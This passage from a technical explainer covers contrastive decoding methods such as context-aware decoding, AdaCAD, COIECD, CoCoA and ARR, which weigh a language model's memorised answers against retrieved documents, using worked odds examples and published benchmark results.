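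Post-training may also make models less likely to combine learned knowledge with information in the prompt. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that when the prompt contained relevant information, models often failed to use their learned knowledge, and even responded that they had too little information to answer. One suggested cause is training in which each answer comes entirely from the prompt or entirely from memory.

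Rentschler and Roberts produced an extreme dependence on context by including the correct answer in the prompt during training on mathematics problems. When they later inserted a random answer instead, a model rewarded for correct results tended to construct an argument for that answer. So did a model rewarded by an evaluator that judged whether the answer was correct. They then had the evaluator judge whether the solution led logically from the problem to its answer, even if that answer was wrong. The model trained this way solved over 80% of the problems correctly despite the misleading number in the prompt.

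## Contrastive decoding: subtracting the prior from the output

A developer who cannot retrain a model can still change how tokens are selected from its output. Contrastive decoding runs the model twice at each step, usually once with the context and once without it. It then favours the tokens that the context made more probable, which in effect subtracts the prior from the output.

### From mutual information to a decoding rule

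The best-known version is context-aware decoding, which Shi and colleagues designed for cases like LLaMA's "Two". It starts from the pointwise mutual information between a token y and the context c, which measures how much more probable the context makes the token:

PMI(y, c) = log [p(y | c, x) / p(y | x)]

The rule multiplies each token's ordinary probability by the ratio inside the logarithm, raised to a power α:

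new p(y) ∝ p(y | c, x) · [p(y | c, x) / p(y | x)]^α

In logarithms, the right-hand side is (1 + α) log p(y | c, x) − α log p(y | x). Within each run, logits differ from log-probabilities only by a constant, so the program can use them directly:

new p(y) = softmax[(1 + α) · logit(y | c, x) − α · logit(y | x)]

With α = 0, this is ordinary decoding. For any two candidates, the new log-odds equal the prior log-odds plus (1 + α)Δ, so the rule multiplies the context shift Δ by 1 + α.

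In the invented World Cup example, the log-odds of "three" over "two" were −2.77 without the document and −0.22 with it, a shift of 2.55. Context-aware decoding changes the log-odds to −0.22 + 2.55α, so the answer becomes "three" when α exceeds about 0.09. At α = 0.5, "three" leads by about 2.9 to 1. A stronger prior requires a larger α. If the model's prior favoured "two" by 99 to 1 and the document produced the same shift, α would have to exceed 0.80.

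Multiplying the shift has some theoretical support. Imran and colleagues found that models changed their log-odds by only 0.30 to 0.48 times as much as Bayes' rule required. If every shift were too small by the same factor, an α between about 1.1 and 2.3 would correct them all. But those figures are averages, and an α that corrects the shifts that are too small will exaggerate any that were already the right size.

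The method needs no training, but it roughly doubles the computation because each new token takes two passes through the network.

### Forerunners and relatives

Shi and colleagues list several earlier uses of the same idea. In 2015, researchers used mutual information to make dialogue systems' replies more varied, because replies such as "I don't know" are probable whatever the other person has written. Coherence boosting (2021) contrasts a model's predictions from the full text with those from a shortened version, which favours words that depend on the distant text left out of the shortened version.

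Classifier-free guidance (2022) applies the formula to diffusion models, which create a picture by removing noise from it step by step. The network predicts the noise ε both with and without the prompt, and the program uses

(1 + α) · ε(with prompt) − α · ε(without prompt)

This guidance strengthens everything the prompt contributes, which may explain why it does not stop the model from producing stock images. A prompt for a clock at 2:35 contributes the word "clock" as well as the time, and most pictures of clocks show 10:10. To subtract the bias toward 10:10, the second prediction would have to come from a prompt for a clock with no time given.

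*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu et al., 2026), a survey of decoding methods, gives the general form of contrastive decoding as softmax[z⁺ + α(z⁺ − z⁻)], where z⁺ are the logits of the desired output and z⁻ are those of a baseline. Contrastive methods differ mainly in their choice of baseline.

For translation, Sennrich and colleagues proposed source-contrastive decoding, which uses the model's output for an unrelated source sentence as the baseline. This suits the failures of older systems, because a sentence like "The staff were very friendly and helpful" is about as probable for one unreadable source as for another, so the subtraction removes most of its advantage. Visual contrastive decoding uses a distorted copy of the picture as the baseline. Given a distorted photograph of a five-legged dog, the model should still answer "four", so the contrast favours "five", but only if the model detects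 some sign of the fifth leg in the clear photograph.

### The original results

Shi and colleagues tested context-aware decoding on models from 2021 to 2023, so their figures are now mainly of historical interest. They used α = 1 for both NQ-Swap (the questions with swapped names) and MemoTrap (the altered proverbs). In MemoTrap, they treated the instruction to end with "early" as the context and "Better late than" as the query. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected answer.

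| Model | NQ-Swap: ordinary | NQ-Swap: context-aware | MemoTrap: ordinary | MemoTrap: context-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 9.6 | 37.7 | 25.8 | 50.6 |
| GPT-Neo 20B | 16.1 | 36.8 | 37.1 | 57.3 |
| FLAN-T5 3B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 69.2 | 72.2 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 73.0 | 77.1 | 82.0 | 88.7 |

The instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 already followed the context in most cases and gained much less. On the unaltered Natural Questions, the larger FLAN-T5 fell from 85.5% to 82.5%, while LLaMA 30B rose from 23.8% to 34.0%. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall to FLAN-T5's training on that dataset.

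Context-aware decoding also improved summaries, with α = 0.5. One article reported the death of the Irish actor Lally. With ordinary decoding, the model gave him a first name, a link to Westminster and an age, none of which came from the article. With context-aware decoding, it named two of his television series, both of which the article mentioned.

### The same multiplication with a false document

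The rule multiplies Δ whether or not the document is true. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90 and "Lyon" 0.02 when asked for the capital of France, and a false document changes these to 0.30 and 0.60. Ordinary decoding now gives the wrong answer, favoring "Lyon" over "Paris" by 2 to 1. The document multiplied those odds by 90, so setting α = 1 multiplies them by 90 again, to 180 to 1.

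*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* reports a real version of this case. Four models answered "Paris" without a document and "Lyon" when given a misleading one. Every contrastive decoding baseline in the paper also produced "Lyon".

The paper places these methods in one family, which multiplies powers of the two distributions:

q(y) ∝ p(y | x)^(1−τ) · p(y | c, x)^τ

This is the prior at τ = 0 and ordinary decoding at τ = 1. Context-aware decoding has τ = 1 + α. The log-odds between two candidates are the prior log-odds plus τΔ, so the preferred answer changes at

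τ* = −(prior log-odds) / Δ

Values of τ between 0 and 1 interpolate between the prior and the contextual distribution. The result is as close as possible to the prior, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, for a given distance from the contextual distribution. Values above 1 extrapolate, which means they go past the contextual distribution. They minimise

KL(q ‖ contextual) − η · KL(q ‖ prior), with τ = 1 / (1 − η)

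The second term rewards distance from the prior, whether or not the prior is correct. At α = 1, each unit of distance from the prior offsets half a unit of distance from the contextual distribution.

No fixed τ gives the right answer in both examples. In the World Cup example τ* is 1.09, and "three" wins only above that value. In the Paris example τ* is 0.85, and "Paris" wins only below it.

### Damage when the document is right

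Extrapolation can also lower the rank of an answer that the document supports. Suppose a document raises the probability of the right answer from 0.90 to 0.95 and also mentions another name, whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.04. At α = 1, the right answer scores 0.95²/0.90, or about 1.0, and the other name scores 0.04²/0.001, or 1.6. The other name now ranks higher, although it was very improbable in both runs.

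Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, give an example of context-aware decoding favoring an irrelevant detail. They gave Llama 3 70B an encyclopedia article about the CN Tower and asked how many steps the tower has. The model responded with the name of a man who climbed the stairs in under eight minutes in 1989. The article had made his name far more probable.

The same arithmetic applies to the token that ends an answer. Suppose that after a correct answer, the odds of stopping rather than continuing are 9 to 1 without the document and 3 to 2 with it. At α = 1, the odds become 4 to 1 for continuing, even though stopping was more likely both with and without the document.

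*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* found that setting α to 1 cut Llama 3 8B's exact matches on Natural Questions from 31.61% to 14.76%. The models failed in different ways on questions they could otherwise answer. Asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama 3 8B correctly wrote "Sudan" but then kept copying from the passage. Qwen 2.5 7B stopped too early, shortening "Greenland shark" to "Greenland". Mistral 7B produced rows of underscores and fragments of web pages.

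Exact matching counts a correct answer followed by extra text as wrong, so the drop is partly due to answers that began correctly but continued too long. But a score that gives partial credit for shared words also fell, from 47.68 to 30.74.

The size of the damage varies greatly between studies, even when the model (Llama 2 13B), question collection (Natural Questions) and α (1) are the same. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports a slight rise in accuracy, from 46.5% to 46.8%. Accuracy fell from 44.3% to 37.9% in the AdaCAD tests and from 46.5% to 30.4% in the 2026 tests. Differences in prompts and in how the program ends an answer probably explain much of this variation, and a method this sensitive to such details is difficult to recommend as a general repair.

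In all of these studies, the rule does more harm when the document agrees with the model's memory. Yuan and colleagues separated the questions by whether the two conflicted, and found that accuracy rose by 2.1 points on questions with a conflict and fell by 5.6 points on the rest.

Wang and colleagues tested context-aware decoding on Llama 3 70B with passages that conflicted with the model's memory and passages that agreed with it. It raised accuracy from 51.6% to 79.6% on NQ-Swap, where they conflict, but lowered it from 88.2% to 64.0% on passages altered to contain the model's own answer. Adding any passage changes many probabilities, so the contrast doesn't vanish when document and memory agree, as it should in principle. The method reordered the 20 most probable tokens about as much with agreement as with conflict.

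### Rules that adjust their own strength

Several later methods choose the strength of the contrast at each token. They differ in what they use as a sign of conflict.

**AdaCAD**, by Wang and colleagues, sets α to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions with and without the context. This is the average divergence of each distribution from their midpoint, and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For long outputs, they set a minimum α of 0.3 because the opening words tend to be generic and the two distributions hardly differ there.

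AdaCAD avoids most of the damage a fixed α causes. With Llama 3 70B, it raised accuracy on NQ-Swap from 55.7% to 70.1% and lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of ordinary trivia questions, from 90.2% to 88.8%. A fixed α of 1 reached 81.3% on NQ-Swap but only 54.6% on TriviaQA. AdaCAD also raised the factual consistency score on a test of dialogue summaries from 76.7 to 85.1.

On questions without deliberate conflicts, though, AdaCAD did no better than ordinary decoding. Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on five collections of such questions, and its accuracy averaged 62.6% with AdaCAD and 62.9% with ordinary decoding. It averaged 59.2% with a fixed α tuned separately for each collection.

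Divergence also misses the strongest cases of prior override, because a strong prior keeps it small even when the document conflicts with the model's memory. When that memory favors two Argentine titles by 99 to 1, the document lowers the probability of "two" only from 0.99 to 0.89. The distributions with and without the document are still similar, so AdaCAD would set α to about 0.04, but correcting the answer takes 0.80.

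**COIECD**, by Yuan and colleagues, applies the contrast only to some tokens. It compares how surprising each token is given the document, −log p(y | c, x), with the entropy of the prior, which measures the model's uncertainty without the document. With their settings, tokens for which the difference falls outside a certain band get the full contrast (α = 1), and the rest keep their ordinary scores.

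The published formula passes the difference between surprise and entropy through a softmax. The entropy is the same for every token at a given step, so it cancels out, and the result depends almost entirely on the run with the document. The contrast applies to any token at least a quarter as probable as the leading one, provided there are at least two such tokens, and to some extremely improbable tokens. COIECD therefore mostly intervenes when the leading tokens have similar probabilities given the document. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't test whether the document conflicts with the model's memory. In the 99-to-1 case, the probability of "three" is too far below that of "two", so the answer stays "two".

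Yuan and colleagues report modest gains on ordinary questions, such as from 46.5% to 47.4% for Llama 2 13B on Natural Questions. The gain almost disappeared when they used passages from a real search system, which were often irrelevant.

**CoCoA** (Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal, 2025) combines three signals into a weight λ, which has the same role as τ. The first is Rényi divergence, another measure of the difference between the distributions, chosen for its sensitivity to improbable tokens. The second is the drop in entropy when the document is added, and the third is the gap between the two most probable tokens given the document.

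The published account of CoCoA is inconsistent. The text describes strong conflict as pushing λ towards 1, which favours the document, but in the formula strong conflict pushes λ towards 0. The formula also keeps λ between 0 and 1, so it can only interpolate. For the World Cup numbers, it gives a λ of about 0.00001, which effectively ignores the document.

*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* reports that the public program instead fixes λ at 0.5 by default and adds a full extra unit of contrast, so τ is always 1.5. This is context-aware decoding with α = 0.5 and no adaptation. Khandelwal and colleagues report large gains, including a rise from 47.8% to 79.2% for Llama 3 8B on NQ-Swap and a smaller rise on Natural Questions. But in the 2026 tests, CoCoA lowered the same model's accuracy on Natural Questions from 31.6% to 22.2%. The original results are weak evidence for the three signals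 until someone establishes which version produced them.

**Adaptive Regime Routing** (ARR) is the 2026 paper's own method and the only one of the four designed to move towards the prior as well as away from it. ARR compares the highest token probability with and without the document. If it is higher with the document, ARR extrapolates with τ = 1 + s, where s is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Otherwise, it interpolates with τ = 1 − s.

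The next table applies these rules to the two invented examples, treating all other answers as a single candidate.

| Rule | True document: odds of "three" to "two" | False document: odds of "Lyon" to "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| No document | 1 to 16 | 1 to 45 |
| Ordinary decoding | 1 to 1.25 | 2 to 1 |
| Context-aware decoding, α = 0.5 | 2.9 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| Context-aware decoding, α = 1 | 10 to 1 | 180 to 1 |
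| AdaCAD | 1.1 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| COIECD | 10 to 1 | 180 to 1 |
| CoCoA, public program | 2.9 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| ARR | 1 to 1.8 | 1 to 2.5 |

None of them gives both "three" and "Paris". ARR recovers "Paris", but it makes the World Cup answer worse than ordinary decoding does.

### Tests with true and false documents

*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* introduces TriState-Bench to test both kinds of document. The researchers collected 6,471 facts and, without providing a document, asked each model about every fact in three different wordings. They counted a fact as known if the model was right all three times and as unknown if it was wrong all three times, and left out the rest. They then built sets of 400 questions for each of three states: correction (only the document is right), resistance (only the model's memory is right) and agreement (both are right).

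The table gives exact matches in percent for two models without instruction tuning.

| Method | Llama 3 8B: correction | Llama 3 8B: resistance | Llama 3 8B: agreement | Qwen 2.5 7B: correction | Qwen 2.5 7B: resistance | Qwen 2.5 7B: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 2.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 0.0 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| Ordinary decoding | 59.5 | 4.5 | 64.8 | 89.5 | 1.0 | 86.0 |
| Context-aware, α = 1 | 21.8 | 0.8 | 21.3 | 25.8 | 0.3 | 36.3 |
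| AdaCAD | 51.5 | 3.3 | 48.5 | 81.3 | 0.8 | 82.3 |
| COIECD | 30.3 | 1.8 | 35.0 | 65.8 | 0.5 | 56.8 |
| CoCoA | 31.3 | 1.0 | 30.0 | 26.5 | 0.3 | 30.8 |
| Fixed τ = 0.5 | 40.8 | 42.5 | 89.3 | 31.3 | 12.5 | 85.5 |
| ARR | 75.0 | 33.3 | 76.8 | 85.8 | 15.8 | 88.3 |

With ordinary decoding, the models almost always accepted the false documents, as most models did in the earlier tests with fluent documents. Accuracy on these documents was therefore already so low that methods that only strengthen the context could reduce it very little. More surprisingly, these methods also reduced accuracy in the correction state, the case they were designed for.

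The paper's definition of correction explains much of this. It assumes that the prior favours the wrong answer and the contextual distribution already favours the right one. The threshold τ* then lies between 0 and 1, and ordinary decoding gives the right answer, so the paper's claim that correction requires extrapolation doesn't follow. In strict prior override, the wrong answer still leads after the model has read the document, and the threshold is above 1. The World Cup case is of this kind, and only extrapolation can correct it.

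The test questions probably include few such cases. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 89.5% of the correction questions correctly with ordinary decoding, so override can explain errors on at most 10.5%, and some of those errors were wrongly formatted answers. On all four models without instruction tuning, even a mild α of 0.25 lowered accuracy in this state. These results show that extrapolation lowers accuracy when the model already follows a correct document, but they are not a fair test of whether extrapolation can repair override.

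Much of ARR's gain for Llama 3 8B also seems to come from the model adding less text after its answers. A fixed τ of 0.75 raised correction accuracy from 59.5% to 70.5%, even though it moved the output towards a prior that was right on only 2% of these questions. The prior can't have supplied the missing answers, but it could have helped the model stop after giving them. This would also explain why Llama 3 8B did better in the agreement state without any document.

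For the other three models without instruction tuning, ARR gained about 15 to 17 points in the resistance state and lost about 2 to 4 in the correction state. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the document is right when it conflicts with the model. For Qwen 2.5 7B, which gained 14.75 points and lost 3.75, ARR does better than ordinary decoding unless more than about 80% of the conflicting documents are right.

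The balance was much less favourable for the chat version of Llama 2 13B. ARR gained 10.5 points in the resistance state but lost 17.8 in the correction state, so it would produce a net gain only if more than about 63% of the conflicting documents were false, and at that rate fixing the system's search would be the better option.

Changing how ARR calculates s mattered less than the choice of which source to favor. With s fixed at 0.5, Qwen 2.5 7B still averaged 59.9% over the three states, compared with 63.3% for the full method and 54.8% for AdaCAD.

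### Confidence is a weak guide to truth

ARR favours the document when the document makes the model more confident. This separates the paper's correction and resistance cases better than measuring the size of the conflict does, but it fails on prior override. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the model favours the wrong one both with and without the document. If the document makes the right answer more probable, but still less probable than the wrong one, the highest probability falls, and ARR always moves the output back towards the prior. There are exceptions when there are more than two possible answers.

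Zhao, Monti and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding*, rely on confidence in a similar way. Their method starts from the logits without any passage and adds the difference between those with a relevant passage and those with an irrelevant one:

softmax[z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)]

The irrelevant passage is a useful refinement because both passages make the prompt longer and change its form, so the subtraction should remove effects that any passage would have. In one example, the relevant passage supports "Nanjing", while the model given the irrelevant passage still favours its remembered answer, "Taipei". The method then subtracts that preference.

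The adaptive version compares C, the highest probability without a passage, with C_R, the highest probability with the relevant passage. It sets α to C_R if C_R is at least C, and to 1 − C otherwise. On TriviaQA with Llama 2 70B, it scored 81.7%, compared with 76.1% for ordinary decoding with a passage and 31.4% for context-aware decoding. But the model scored 79.7% without any passage, so staying close to the prior worked well on those questions. In the World Cup example, C is 0.80 and C_R is 0.50, so α is only 0.2. If the irrelevant passage did not change the probabilities, "two" would lead by about 10 to 1.

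No rule that uses only the model's output distributions with and without a document can tell whether the document is false or the model's memory is out of date. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.90 from memory and, after reading a document, gives a different answer 0.60. The document is probably false if the question is about a capital city, but probably an update if it is about a player's current team. The rule has to treat both cases alike because the numbers are the same, though it can be right on average for a particular mix of questions. The confidence-based correction in *ClashEval* had this weakness too, since it made models reject more correct documents.

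To do better, a rule needs information from outside the two distributions. *Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2026) uses the search system's relevance scores. The method answers questions about pictures, such as when a tower was built, using several retrieved articles. It runs the model separately with each article and once with none, then adds up the logits with a different weight for each run.

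If w₁ is the normalised relevance of the best article and w_j that of another, the other article's weight is

α_j = M − (M − m) · (w₁ − w_j) / w₁

In one setup, M is 4 and m is −1. The best article has a weight of 4, an article half as relevant has a weight of 1.5, and any article less than a fifth as relevant has a negative weight. The run without an article always has a weight of −1, which subtracts the prior. The method did better than other decoding methods on three test collections, whether the search results were good or poor.

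Kim and colleagues also average the predictions from the most relevant articles, then exclude any token with less than a fifth of the top token's probability. A limit like this would have excluded the irrelevant name in the earlier example, which had a probability of 0.04 against 0.95, but it would not have prevented the runaway answer, because continuing was nearly as probable as stopping.

A relevant source can still be false. The joke about putting glue in pizza sauce was highly relevant to a question about pizza, so this method would have given it a large weight. Scoring each source's reliability would address the problem more directly, but the scores would have to come from outside the model's token probabilities.

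### Access to the probabilities

All of these methods need the model's scores for the whole vocabulary at every step, from at least two runs. Developers can easily get these scores from an open model. Commercial services usually return only the text, or the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, so their customers cannot use the methods. The companies that run the models could, but the published tests mostly cover open models from 2022 to 2024 and do not show whether the leading models of 2026 would benefit.

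Models that reason before answering raise a further difficulty, because both runs continue from the same words, including any that the model has already taken from the document. If the model has written that Argentina won in 1978, 1986 and 2022, the run without the document also contains those years and will probably predict "three" as well. The contrast is therefore small just before the answer, so it has to influence the model earlier, while the model is choosing what to take from the document. If the model has instead written that the document must be mistaken, both runs continue from that claim, and subtracting one from the other does not remove it.
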